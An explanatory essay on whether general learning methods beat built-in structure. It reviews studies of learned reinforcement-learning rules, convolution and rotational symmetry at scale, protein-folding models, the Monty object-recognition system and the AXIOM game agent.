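AdA learned to adapt to new tasks, but people had designed the reinforcement-learning algorithm that trained it. Another DeepMind team set out to learn that algorithm too. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) presented an early version, a rule discovered in toy environments that also worked to some extent on Atari games. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, took the idea much further.

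Their system, DiscoRL, uses two kinds of network. Ordinary agents play games, and a "meta-network" determines how they learn. An agent with weights θ updates them by

θ ← θ − α · ∇L_η(θ)

where α is the size of the step and ∇ gives the direction in which the loss L_η rises fastest. Engineers normally write the loss by hand, for instance to make an agent better at predicting its future reward. In DiscoRL, the meta-network, with weights η, computes it from the agent's predictions and rewards. Some of these predictions have no assigned meaning, so the system can discover for itself what is worth predicting.

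The meta-network starts out random, so the agents' learning rule is random too. Hundreds of agents play in different environments using the same rule. The outer loop estimates how a small change to η would have affected their performance, adjusts η accordingly, and repeats. A new agent can use the finished rule to learn a game from scratch, but it still needs ordinary training, so it doesn't adapt within a few attempts as AdA did.

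The team discovered one rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games. It outperformed many human-designed rules on those games and on some benchmarks not used in its discovery. The results on new benchmarks are more informative, since the outer loop had tuned the rule for Atari. The team discovered a second rule, Disco103, by adding ProcGen, a collection of generated games, and DMLab-30, a set of 3D tasks. They then tested both rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, three games they had not used to discover either rule. Oh and colleagues report that the discovered rules improved with the number, variety and complexity of the environments, and with the total amount of experience. The rules also worked for agents with many more weights than those used in discovery.

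Language models can also search for such rules. In *RLDiscover* (October 2026), they edit the code of three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, and the system trains agents to see which edits help. The resulting programs learned better than the originals and completed some tasks on which an original had failed. People can read these programs much more easily than a rule stored in a network's weights. Similar changes appeared in independent searches, so at least some of them are probably not just lucky adjustments to one task.

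### For or against the bitter lesson?

These results mostly support Sutton. DiscoRL is the clearest case, because it replaced a component that experts had refined for decades with a learned one, which improved as the team added experience. AdA supports him too, because it learned to explore without a programmed procedure for forming or rejecting hypotheses. It tries different combinations of objects and then repeats what worked, which Bauer and colleagues call "hypothesis-driven" exploration. They base this description on its behaviour, so it is unclear whether AdA represents anything like explicit hypotheses internally.

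People still contributed a great deal. DiscoRL's designers decided what information the meta-network receives and what form a rule can take, which excludes learning methods of any other form. They also relied on games with a ready-made score. Sutton could accept these choices as part of a general method for discovery. XLand is harder to reconcile with his advice, because its designers decided that practice with movable objects and rules for combining them would be useful. AdA's failure to use one object as a tool suggests how much depends on such decisions. Its designers could add more tasks with tools, but they would first have to notice the gap.

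Neither project tested its system against an agent with objects built in, such as AXIOM. AdA shows that a general method can learn to experiment if it gets enough practice, but it had 400 years of play, and a more structured agent might learn to do so with much less.

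## Convolution and symmetry: built-in visual structure measured at scale

To measure the value of built-in structure, researchers have to train networks with and without it, using several amounts of data and computation. They have done this for convolution and symmetry. Both are far simpler than a built-in notion of objects, but they are easy to add or leave out, so experiments can show whether they change the offset of a scaling curve or its exponent.

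### What the two kinds of structure assume

Convolution applies one small filter across the whole picture. This builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. With a 3-by-3 filter, a convolutional layer needs only nine weights to turn one grid of numbers into another. A layer that connected every pixel of a 224-by-224 picture to every position in an equally large output would need about 2.5 billion weights and would have to learn to detect an edge separately in each place.

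The assumption that position doesn't matter is an example of equivariance. A function f is equivariant if

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

for every input x and every transformation g of some kind, such as shifts or rotations. Transforming the input therefore has the same effect as transforming the output. For example, take a row of six pixels and a filter that subtracts from each pixel the one to its left:

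```
            input            output
Original    0 0 5 5 0 0      0 0 5 0 -5 0
Shifted     0 0 0 5 5 0      0 0 0 5 0 -5
```

Here g moves everything one pixel to the right, and the output moves with it.

Ordinary convolution doesn't do the same for rotations, which matter a lot in physics and chemistry. If a molecule turns by 90 degrees, the forces on its atoms turn by the same angle. Designers can build a network that follows this rule exactly. A simpler alternative is data augmentation, where they train an ordinary network on randomly rotated copies of the examples so that it learns the rule approximately.

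### Vision Transformers against convolutional networks

In the best-known test of convolution, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google (2020) cut each picture into patches, typically 16 by 16 pixels, and gave them to a transformer as if they were words in a sentence. This Vision Transformer has to learn from examples which patches are neighbours.

The team compared the transformers with ResNets, a standard convolutional design, using three training sets of 1.3 million, 14 million and 303 million labelled images. The ResNets were more accurate after training on the smallest set, but the transformers overtook them with the larger sets. When trained on random subsets of the largest set, one transformer did much worse than a ResNet that needed similar compute with 9 million images, but better with 90 million.

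The largest transformer scored 88.55% on ImageNet, compared with 87.54% for a large ResNet trained on the same 303 million pictures. The transformer used about a quarter of the computation, 2,500 core-days on Google's AI chips against 9,900. Another convolutional network scored 88.5% but used 12,300 core-days.

The curves crossed as the data grew, so the plainer network's curve was steeper over this range. When data were plentiful, the transformers needed only a quarter to a half of the computation for the same accuracy, which looks more like a better offset than a steeper slope. This reading is rough because Dosovitskiy and colleagues didn't fit exponents. They also tested hybrids, which passed the picture through a convolutional network before the transformer. The hybrids were slightly better at small budgets, but their advantage vanished in larger models, as one would expect if convolution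 is a substitute for training data.

The comparison was a little unfair to convolution, though, because ResNets were already an old design. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) presented ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional network that competed well with the leading vision transformers on several benchmarks. In a larger test, *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues trained convolutional networks called NFNets on about four billion labelled pictures, for 400 to 110,000 core-hours each. They compared the best one with published transformers trained on a slightly smaller version of the same collection.

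| Network | Type | Training, in core-hours on the same chip | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

The core-hours are estimates, and NFNets run less efficiently on other chips. Still, convolution was neither a clear advantage nor a handicap at this scale. The NFNets' error fell along a straight line on logarithmic axes, consistent with a power law, but Smith and colleagues gave no exponent and had no matching curve for the transformers, so their result can't show that the exponents are equal. It does suggest that the ResNets of 2020 fell behind because of their particular design, not because convolution itself severely limits performance.

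Smith and colleagues conclude that their work "reinforces the bitter lesson", because computation and data matter most once a network is sensibly designed. But their work supports only half of Sutton's argument, because he also expected built-in knowledge to hinder progress eventually, and convolution hadn't done so with four billion training images.

Convolution is still in use in 2026, and it can evidently work together with large-scale training. *Effects of model architecture and learning strategies on deep learning-based recognition* (2026), a study of microscope images from wastewater treatment, used several ConvNeXt networks, some of which had learned by imitating DINOv3, a general image model trained without labels.

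### Does rotational symmetry matter at scale?

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, went further than the convolution studies by fitting a scaling law to each kind of network. They simulated 400,000 scenes in which three to ten solid objects fall and collide. A network received the objects' positions at two moments and had to predict the next. One transformer was equivariant to rotations, shifts and reflections, and the other was not. With training budgets C between 10^16 and 10^19 arithmetic operations, the best achievable errors were

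plain transformer: error = 1.03 / C^0.268

equivariant transformer: error = 0.14 / C^0.236

The exponents are too uncertain to tell apart, with 95% intervals of 0.213–0.284 and 0.212–0.267. Symmetry changed the offset but had no detectable effect on the exponent. The equivariant transformer had about half the error of the plain transformer throughout the range. According to the fitted law, the plain transformer would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its error. Extrapolated, the two fitted curves cross at around 10^27 operations, a hundred million times the largest budget tested, though given the uncertainty they may never cross.

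The practical advantage may be much smaller. Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, but one model could take up to ten times as long to train as another with the same count. The equivariant transformer used the hardware less efficiently, so it could lose most of a 13-fold advantage until someone writes faster software for it.

With few different scenes, the plain transformer did much worse than the model with built-in symmetry, but it caught up when the researchers augmented the data with random transformations and trained for thousands of passes. Even with practically unlimited data, though, it still needed more computation to perform as well.

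Both transformers in this experiment had a good deal of physics built in. Half of their attention was restricted to parts of the same object, and the software forced every object to move as a rigid whole. Brehmer and colleagues found that enforcing rigidity improved the predictions substantially. They measured the value of adding symmetry to a network that already had information about the objects built in, so the experiment doesn't show how a completely unstructured network would have done.

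### Atoms and the disputed exponent

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found a much larger effect in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecular structures to predict their energy and the forces on their atoms. Chemists can calculate these from quantum mechanics, but only slowly.

| Network | Geometry built in | Compute exponent | Error removed by 10 times the compute |
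|---|---|---|---|
| MPNN | No rotational symmetry | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | Vectors that turn with the molecule | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles, which rotation leaves unchanged | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | More detailed quantities that turn with the molecule | 0.403 | 60% |

In these experiments, the structured networks improved faster as computation increased, so their lead grew. This also held when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured training time instead of theoretical operations. They also tried to teach the plain network the symmetry by adding five rotated copies of each molecule to its training objective. Training then took six times as much computation, and the compute exponent did not change.

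If the result holds at larger scales, Sutton's advice is wrong for this problem. But the four networks differ in more than symmetry. GemNet-OC, for example, lets a single message between atoms depend on four atoms, which may be why it beats EGNN. A cleaner test varied the level of geometric detail within eSEN, and more detail raised the exponent. All versions of eSEN are equivariant, however, so this test supports richer geometry but provides little evidence about symmetry itself. The largest models also had to fit on a single graphics processor, which limited their size.

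The plain network in the table wasn't a transformer either, because Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found ordinary transformers unstable on this task. Kreiman, Bai and colleagues at Berkeley got one to work in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors* (2025). They trained a transformer with a billion weights on four million molecular structures and compared it with an eSEN model that had six million weights, using the same data and the same theoretical amount of training computation for both. The transformer's accuracy was competitive, and it trained and ran faster in practice despite being more than 150 times larger.

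It had also learned much of the structure that designers usually supply. When the researchers rotated a molecule, the predicted forces rotated with it almost perfectly, with a similarity above 0.99, where 1 is exact. In the early layers, attention between atoms weakened with distance and dropped off at about 6 to 12 ångströms. Designers of conventional networks often choose a cutoff in that range by hand.

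This is strong evidence that a general network can discover such rules, at least when it has millions of examples. It is weaker evidence about the exponent, because Kreiman and colleagues matched the two systems at only one budget. Their transformer's error fell predictably with scale, but they didn't fit a curve for eSEN. Repeating the comparison with 10 and 100 times the computation would test Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's prediction that eSEN should outperform the transformer by a growing margin.

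Smaller studies from 2026 haven't settled the matter:

- *Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures* (2026) tested networks that estimate the effect of fluid motions too small for a simulation to represent. An equivariant convolutional network beat plain ones at every dataset size and improved more steeply with data, so structure seems to have raised the data exponent. But among networks that used information from only one point in the fluid, the equivariant one was worse at every size.
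- In *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models* (2026), an equivariant world model predicted the next step 2.4 to 3.3 times as accurately as a plain one after training on up to 500 episodes. By about 1,000 episodes its lead had disappeared. Here structure was useful mainly as a substitute for data.
- *Symmetry-Informed Deep Learning for Electromagnetic Scattering* (2026) reports that equivariant networks kept a lead even with large datasets. Part of this lead came from stopping all the networks after the same number of passes. With augmentation, the plain networks might eventually catch up, but only after an extremely large number of passes.

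The August 2026 tutorial *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* describes similar disagreement in the wider literature. Some researchers suspect that exact symmetry makes networks scale worse, partly by making them harder to train. Others have found that networks with built-in symmetry improve faster as data grow, while augmentation gives better accuracy when data are scarce. This contradicts the usual expectation that structure helps most with little data. The tutorial recommends more side-by-side comparisons, which seems right, because the answer so far depends on the task and on which networks researchers compare.

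A practical argument for built-in structure, whatever the exponent, is that researchers may never have enough data to reach the point where it stops helping. According to the fluids study, equivariance matters less with very large models and datasets, but the typical ones in fluid modelling are well below that size.

### What AlphaFold 3 dropped and kept

DeepMind's AlphaFold systems for predicting protein shapes are evidence for both sides. The blogger lydianottingham lists AlphaFold 2 as an example of the bitter lesson, because a network trained on known structures replaced energy formulas that researchers had refined for decades. But its designers also built a lot of new structure into that network.

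Some of this structure concerns pairs of amino acids, the units that make up a protein. AlphaFold 2 keeps a set of features for every pair and revises them with "triangle updates". The update for amino acids A and B also uses the features that relate each of them to a third amino acid, C, which helps keep the distances between them consistent with the triangle inequality.

DeepMind dropped equivariance in AlphaFold 3, released in 2024. Brehmer and colleagues report that its developers found no benefit in an equivariant design and used an ordinary one with data augmentation. But DeepMind kept the pair features and the triangle updates. *TurboPairFormer* (October 2026) describes faster software for the triangle calculations in OpenFold3, an open system that follows AlphaFold 3, so this part of the design is still in use. AlphaFold 3 shows that developers can remove one kind of structure from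 a leading system and keep the rest. It was released without scaling curves for the two designs, so it isn't evidence about either the offset or the exponent.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) at Apple then removed the triangles too. Their model, *SimpleFold*, uses only general-purpose transformer blocks, with up to three billion weights, and learns the symmetry from random rotations. The table gives the average TM-score, which measures how well the predicted overall shape matches the real one (1 is perfect). CASP14 is the harder test.

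| System | Pair features and triangles | Compares related proteins | CAMEO22 | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Yes | Yes | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | Yes | No | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold | No | No | 0.837 | 0.720 |

SimpleFold is well behind AlphaFold 2 on the harder proteins, but AlphaFold 2 also looks up related proteins and compares their sequences, which gives it information SimpleFold doesn't have. ESMFold is a fairer comparison because it and SimpleFold both get their sequence information from a protein language model. SimpleFold did slightly better than ESMFold on one test and slightly worse on the other, so the triangle updates don't seem to be essential.

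SimpleFold also improved with size, from 0.611 on CASP14 with 100 million weights to 0.720 with three billion. But the largest model was also trained on more data, and Wang and colleagues had no structured networks of matching sizes to compare with SimpleFold, so the scaling exponents remain unknown.

But most of SimpleFold's training data came from systems with built-in structure. Only about 160,000 of its training examples were protein structures determined by experiment, while nearly nine million more were predictions from AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold. The general network therefore learned from examples that the triangle updates had helped to produce, and it might have done much worse with the experimental data alone. Once a system with built-in structure has generated enough data, its successor may no longer need that structure, but this doesn't show that the structure was unnecessary to begin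 with.

### Outside the training range

Nearly all these experiments tested networks on examples similar to their training data. For flexible intelligence, how they handle unfamiliar examples matters more. *Certified World Models* (2026) describes a small experiment in which networks trained on situations from only 50 degrees of a circle and then made predictions for the whole circle.

The plain network ranged from 3,800 to 337,000 weights. Within the 50 degrees, the largest version beat an equivariant network 56 times smaller. Outside that range, its error was still 10 to 155 times higher than the equivariant network's. The equivariant network's error was almost the same at every angle because f(g · x) = g · f(x), so a network that gives the right answer at one angle must also give it at all the others.

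In this experiment, structure did more than shift or tilt the curve. Outside the training range, the plain network's error levelled off far above the structured network's, and adding weights didn't help. Sutton expects built-in knowledge to cause such a plateau, but here the lack of it did. Training on examples rotated around the full circle closed the gap, but that also depends on human knowledge, because somebody has to know to prepare for rotation. With an unfamiliar puzzle or game, a designer usually can't know in advance which changes will matter.

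## Monty: perception by testing hypotheses about objects

Some changes are easy to anticipate. Household objects appear at new angles, and a person or robot usually sees only part of them. Monty, an open-source system from the Thousand Brains Project in California, has the geometry of such changes built in. It moves a small sensor over an object and keeps a score for each hypothesis about the object's identity and angle. This is a very literal version of hypothesis-based perception, and it uses no deep learning.

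### The Thousand Brains theory

The neocortex, the large outer layer of the mammalian brain, consists of many similar columns of neurons. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that mammalian intelligence comes from repeating one unit, the column, many times. Jeff Hawkins, who co-founded the research company Numenta, built the Thousand Brains theory on that idea with his colleagues.

Hawkins and colleagues hold that every column learns whole objects. In the conventional account, columns in the first visual areas detect simple features such as edges, and later areas combine these into objects. A column receives input from only a small patch of skin or retina. In their theory, as the patch moves, the column tracks the patch's location on the object and stores what it senses there. Each location is given by coordinates in a reference frame that is fixed to the object and turns with it.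 Many columns model the same object separately, then reach a consensus about what it is.

The Thousand Brains Project's *FAQ* on Monty gives one argument for the theory. To predict that a finger sliding up a mug will soon reach the rim, a column needs information about where on the mug the finger is and which way it is moving. The team admits, however, that it doesn't know exactly what the "whole objects" in early visual areas would be.

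Monty could be useful even if the theory is wrong about the brain. It has no simulated neurons, and its method resembles the particle filters that engineers use in robotics. With a particle filter, a robot that has lost track of its position keeps many guesses about where it is, updates them all as it moves, and drops those that don't fit what its sensors detect.

### Sensors, models and messages

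*The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) describes Monty's design, and *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) reports the first measurements of what it can do.

A sensor module processes the raw input, which in the experiments was a 64-by-64-pixel image of a small patch of the object, with the colour and distance of each pixel. From this, the module calculates the patch's location, the direction the surface faces, and the directions in which it curves most and least. It also measures the colour and how strongly the surface curves.

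A learning module corresponds to a cortical column. It stores models of objects and uses them to identify the object the sensor is on. The motor system moves the sensor, either by turning it in place like an eye or by sliding it along the surface like a finger. These parts all exchange messages in one format, a location and an orientation with optional features, so a designer can add a new kind of sensor without changing the learning modules.

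Monty's model of an object is a list of points. Each point has a location x_i, a surface orientation S_i and features such as colour, all in the object's own reference frame. In training, the researchers gave Monty each object's identity and exact rotation. Monty scanned the surface and stored each point in a single step, skipping those too similar to points it already had. It normally scanned each object in 14 rotations, which correspond to the six faces and eight corners of a cube.

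### From the first patch to a decision

To recognise an object, Monty starts with one patch and considers every stored point that the patch might be. Suppose the sensor measures a surface orientation S. If it is at stored point i, the object's rotation R must turn S_i into S:

S = R · S_i, and therefore R = S · S_i⁻¹

Monty does this calculation for the stored points of every object it has learned, which produces thousands of hypotheses. Each hypothesis has an object, a rotation, a location on the object and an amount of evidence. Because Monty calculates the rotations instead of choosing them from a list, it can recognise an object at an angle it has never seen.

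The sensor then moves by some distance and direction v, and Monty updates each hypothesis:

x ← x + R⁻¹ · v

e ← e + shape match + feature match

Here x is the hypothesized location on the object and e is the evidence. R⁻¹ converts the movement from the room's coordinates to the object's. For example, if a mug is lying on its side, moving the sensor up takes it around the wall of the mug instead of towards the rim.

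Monty compares the new patch with what its model contains near x. The shape match depends on the surface's orientation and can be negative. The feature match depends on colour and how strongly the surface curves, and can't fall below zero. Together they change the evidence by between −1 and +2 at each step, according to Clay and colleagues.

Imagine that Monty is looking at a red mug with its handle on the right, and also has a model of a red bowl. The table follows three of its hypotheses, with invented values:

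| Observation | Mug, handle on the right | Mug, handle on the left | Bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, curved wall | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Rim, directly above | +1.8 | +1.8 | +1.4 |
| Red surface, to the right and further back | +1.7 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| More of that surface, lower down | +1.9 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Total | 6.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The first two observations hardly separate the hypotheses. The third patch is on the handle. It is red and curved, like many parts of the bowl, but the bowl has no surface there, so the bowl hypothesis loses a point. The bowl does have a wall near the fourth patch. The wall's colour matches but it faces the wrong way, so the evidence for the bowl still falls. If Monty is set to stop once the best hypothesis is 5 points ahead, it now reports a mug with its handle on the right. It also stops after a maximum number of steps, typically 500, and then reports the leading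 hypothesis.

Adding up the scores is a little like using Bayes' rule, where log probabilities add up as independent evidence arrives. But Goria (2026), in *Reference frames are the static limit of a dynamical representation*, points out that Monty's scores aren't calibrated probabilities. A lead of 5 points doesn't correspond to any particular chance of being right.

### Choosing where to look, and voting

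Random movements could take a long time to find the handle. Monty can instead place the models of its two leading candidates on top of each other, in their supposed positions, and pick the point

i* = argmax_i min_j ‖x_i − y_j‖

where the x_i are points on the leading object and the y_j are points on its rival. This is the point on the leading object that lies farthest from any part of the other one. If the candidates are a mug and a soup can, it will be on the handle. The same method can separate two rotations of one object. In the simulator, the sensor jumps straight to the chosen point.

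Monty can also use several sensors, each with its own learning module, and let the modules vote. Suppose one sensor is on the front of an object and another is 5 cm to the right. If the object is a mug with its handle on the right, the second sensor should be on the handle. The first module therefore shifts the location in its hypothesis by the offset between the sensors, scales its evidence to between −1 and 1, and sends both to the second module. The second module adds this vote to the evidence for its own hypotheses that place its sensor near the same point on the same object. The two modules' hypotheses therefore have to match on where the object is as well as what it is.

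### Results on 77 household objects

Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty on the YCB set, which contains digital scans of 77 household objects such as a banana, a power drill and a mustard bottle. Each object appeared alone in a simulator.

| Test condition | Correct object | Median rotation error |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations from training | 98.6% | 0° |
| The same, with sensor noise | 95.1% | 3° |
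| New random rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New rotations and noise | 88.1% | 6° |
| New rotations, noise, and every surface blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The noise moved each sensed location by about 2 mm, tilted each surface orientation by about 2 degrees, and included smaller disturbances. Monty had not encountered this noise in training. Some objects, such as bowls, look the same in several rotations. When Monty couldn't tell a set of rotations apart over several steps, it reported them all, and the researchers scored the one closest to the true rotation. They checked that the rotated models nearly coincided, so this scoring doesn't seem to have understated the errors by much.

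Turning everything blue lowered Monty's score by 15 points to 73%, so Monty does use colour. That is still a good score, because many of the objects have similar shapes. Leadholm and colleagues wrote a scoring rule in which a wrong shape counts against a hypothesis and a wrong colour doesn't, so they overstate the case when they write that Monty's emphasis on shape emerged naturally from its design. They chose the rule because people also recognise objects mainly by shape.

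Using hypotheses to direct movement helped only a little. A finger-like sensor that followed edges and curves without using any hypotheses identified 95.6% of objects and took a median of 30 steps. Adding jumps to the most informative point raised this to 96.4% and cut the median to 28 steps. Most of the benefit of movement seems to come from being able to travel around the object at all. The team expects the jumps to matter more when objects are harder to tell apart.

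Voting saved far more steps as the number of modules grew, while accuracy stayed about the same. However, the system stopped as soon as two modules had reached a decision. With more modules, the two fastest would tend to finish sooner even without voting, so some of the saving may have come from this stopping rule.

### The comparison with a Vision Transformer

Leadholm and colleagues compared Monty with Vision Transformers trained on one picture, including depth, for each object and rotation, or 1,078 pictures for 14 rotations. The main network had about 86 million weights and had already trained on 14 million labelled photographs. They added an input for depth, replaced the output layer to predict both object and rotation, and trained all the weights for 25 passes through the pictures. Another network started from random weights and trained for 75 passes. They tuned the training settings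 extensively but didn't use data augmentation.

All the systems then had to recognise the objects in five new rotations. Monty had to look from a fixed position, without its jumps, so that, like the other systems, it couldn't see around an object. After one view of each object, Monty identified about 50% of them, compared with about 30% for the network trained from scratch and 1.3% for guessing. After eight views Monty reached 88%, although its mean rotation error was still 46 degrees. The pre-trained network learned to identify the objects about as quickly as Monty but predicted their rotations less accurately.

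The Thousand Brains Project announced these results on its forum in *Major Milestone Alert*, claiming that Monty "outperforms Vision Transformers". The paper more cautiously reports that the pre-trained network matched Monty's accuracy at identifying objects, and says that the main purpose wasn't to prove Monty superior to all other learning systems.

The fixed viewpoint handicapped Monty, but other choices favoured it. A plain transformer is a weak baseline when it has only about a thousand pictures to learn from, since Dosovitskiy and colleagues had found that convolutional networks did better than transformers even with 1.3 million. The transformers also had to learn from examples how an object's appearance changes as it turns, while Monty could calculate this. A network designed for three-dimensional points, or one trained on artificially rotated views, would have been a stronger baseline.

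Monty also had to recognise only the same scanned mug it had studied, never a different one. Pre-training on millions of photographs teaches a network what mugs have in common, but that knowledge was of little use in this test.

Monty's advantage in computation is larger and harder to explain away. Leadholm and colleagues estimate that its training took 528 million times fewer arithmetic operations than the pre-trained network's. Nearly all of the network's operations came from pre-training, which made 90 passes through 14 million pictures, or about 1.3 billion picture-passes. But many users can share one pre-trained network, and learning the YCB objects added only 25 passes through 1,078 pictures, or about 27,000 picture-passes. If we count only these, Monty still needed about 11,000 times fewer operations. This extra training would still be a small job for a modern graphics processor, so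 the saving matters most for devices that have to keep learning with little power.

Monty beat a network trained from scratch on the same amount of data and used far less computation, but it started with knowledge of three-dimensional space that the network had to learn.

### Learning one object after another

Neural networks often forget old tasks when they learn new ones, because training changes weights that the old tasks depend on. To test for this, Leadholm and colleagues trained each system on the 77 objects one at a time, without going back to earlier ones. Monty's accuracy on all the objects learned so far declined only slightly, mostly because there were more objects to confuse. The pre-trained transformer forgot nearly all the objects except the most recent ones.

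Monty's result follows almost directly from its design, since it stores each object in a separate model and doesn't change the others when it learns a new one. One could object that it avoids forgetting by using more memory for each new object. The team replies that Monty stored only about 4 million values after learning all 77 objects, compared with the transformer's 86 million weights, and that a related system with fixed memory also resisted forgetting.

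That is a reasonable answer, but the test put the transformer at a particular disadvantage. A network that sees only mugs for a while can reduce its error by answering "mug" to everything. A better comparison would be a system that keeps the pre-trained weights fixed, stores the network's description of each training picture, and compares new pictures with those descriptions, since it wouldn't overwrite anything either.

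### What Monty can't do yet

In the published tests, Monty had to recognize one motionless object at a time, in a simulator that gave it exact positions apart from any noise the researchers added. According to the Thousand Brains Project's *Benchmark Experiments*, Monty derives location, surface direction and curvature from a depth image, so an ordinary photograph would not be enough. During training, the team gave Monty each object's name and rotation, although they eventually want it to learn without labels.

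Leadholm and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested Monty on objects made of other objects, objects that change their behaviour, or actions that alter the world. They also haven't tested it on language or abstract reasoning. The Thousand Brains theory applies to both, because it holds that people also organise ideas such as mathematics in reference frames. The project suggests treating reading as the movement of a sensor through a space of sentences, but Monty can't do this yet.

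Monty can learn a new object quickly, which is a narrow form of flexible intelligence. But its hypotheses can only be about which known object is present, how it is rotated, and where the sensor is on it. Sutton warns about this kind of restriction. Monty has no way to represent a rule such as "coloured cells fall until they hit something", whereas Schema's language model can write a hypothesis about a game's rules as a program.

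*Temporal Coding as a Substrate for Sensorimotor Object Inference* (May 2026) argues that Monty discards the order in which sensations arrive, although the Thousand Brains theory treats order as fundamental. Discarding order is arguably an advantage with a mug, because Monty can recognise the mug along a path it has never taken before. Order matters much more for a door that opens or a machine that goes through a cycle.

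General-purpose AI agents also have trouble with this kind of perception. In *MNIST-PRO*, a 2026 benchmark, agents have to identify handwritten digits from partial glimpses. They struggled to combine the glimpses, often stopped exploring too early, and often kept a wrong first guess despite later evidence against it. Monty's method explicitly addresses how to combine glimpses and revise wrong guesses, but it would need a suitable sensor module before anyone could compare it with those agents on flat pictures.

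### Adding motion in 2026

The most informative new results come from outside the project. In November 2026 Goria reran Monty's benchmarks in another simulator. With familiar rotations, Monty got 220 of 231 trials right (95%), compared with the project's published 98.3%. With noise and random rotations, it got 201 or 202 right (about 87%), close to the original result.

Goria then extended Monty to moving objects. Four simulated boxes looked identical, but each had a weight hidden in a different place, so Monty couldn't identify them by their surfaces better than chance (25%). Goria gave Monty the laws of motion for rigid objects and let it estimate how each box's mass was distributed from eight practice throws. When an unidentified box was thrown, Monty predicted its flight under each hypothesis about which box it was, and lowered the evidence for hypotheses that predicted badly. After three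 throws, it identified 79% of the boxes. On similar sets of household objects with hidden weights, it identified 78%.

A separate physics program that read Monty's hypotheses only once identified 68% of the boxes. When it read them again after every throw, it identified 84%, not significantly different from the built-in version's result. The benefit therefore came from applying the new evidence while Monty was still revising its hypotheses. Because these hypotheses are explicit, Goria could add a new kind of evidence without retraining the whole system. But the added physics was also human knowledge and covers only rigid objects.

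Discovering without labels that several different objects share one surface was harder. Goria's system discovered all four boxes, but had to revisit stored throws to sort them correctly. It divided four versions of a mustard bottle into nine objects.

### Can it scale?

The Thousand Brains Project's *FAQ* answers this question by pointing to Monty's modular design. A simple application might need one learning module, while a complex one could use thousands, some stacked in a hierarchy. The team expects a long period of investment with little return before the benefits compound. It also predicts that adding small features to language models will bring "diminishing returns over the next few years". ARC-AGI scores have risen since 2025 and show no sign of diminishing returns yet.

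In the voting experiment, extra modules made Monty faster but not more accurate. The computation it needs to recognise an object grows in proportion to the number of objects it knows, so with 7,700 objects instead of 77, it would need about 100 times as much. Leadholm and colleagues hope to avoid this growth by merging similar models and reusing parts, so that models of many vehicles could share one model of a wheel.

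*The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (2025) proposes how the brain could represent such compositions. The Thousand Brains Project is taking longer to turn the proposal into results. In January 2026, the team was still discussing how to show the benefits and whether to write a paper about them, according to *Brainstorming How to Demonstrate Benefits of Compositional Models* (2026). The project's forum also lists work that year on scenes with several objects and on medical ultrasound, and a February talk, *A Thousand Brains on a Thousand Chips* (2026), covered running Monty on different kinds of processor.

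These plans address how much computation a larger Monty would need, but not whether its accuracy would keep improving with more computation. Leadholm and colleagues varied the number of views and modules but used the same 77 objects throughout. A stronger test would give Monty and a pre-trained network thousands of objects, including new examples of familiar kinds, and measure how each system's accuracy changes with the computation it uses.

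## AXIOM: a game-playing agent with objects built in

To play even a simple video game, an agent has to predict how objects will move and what will happen when they meet. Monty's developers have tested it only on motionless objects. AXIOM, from VERSES AI, also starts with built-in assumptions about objects, but it uses them to choose its actions. Heins, Van de Maele, Tschantz and colleagues (2025) report in *AXIOM* that it learns simple arcade games from pixels within 10,000 steps, or about 12 minutes of play. It uses neither a neural network nor gradient descent.

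### Four mixture models

AXIOM's world model consists of four mixture models. A mixture model treats data as coming from several clusters and estimates which cluster produced each observation.

The slot mixture model divides the picture into objects. It describes a pixel by its colour and position, and an object by a typical colour, a centre, a width and a height. It assigns each pixel to the object that fits it best, so a patch of red pixels near the left edge becomes one red object.

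The identity mixture model sorts these objects into types by colour and shape, so what AXIOM learns about one falling apple applies to every other apple.

The transition mixture model is a library of simple motions, such as falling or sliding. Each motion l predicts an object's next state from its last one:

x_t = D_l · x_{t−1} + b_l

Here x contains the object's position and velocity, among other things, and D_l and b_l are fixed numbers that define the motion. AXIOM represents a complicated path as a series of these simple motions, and all objects share the same library of motions.

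The recurrent mixture model learns how objects interact and when rewards occur. It clusters snapshots of individual objects. Each snapshot records the object's position, speed, and type, the type and distance of the nearest other object, the player's action, the reward, and the motion that followed. AXIOM then predicts an object's next motion and the reward from the clusters that best fit the current situation.

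### Growing and merging

All four models start small and add clusters when the existing ones fit badly. For a new observation y, AXIOM finds the cluster c that explains it best and keeps it there if

log p(y | c) ≥ log p₀(y) + log α

where p₀(y) is the probability that an empty new cluster would give to y, and α sets how readily the model grows. If p₀(y) is 0.01 and α is 0.1, the best existing cluster has to give y a probability of at least 0.001. Otherwise AXIOM creates a new cluster from this single observation, up to limits such as 32 objects and 500 motions.

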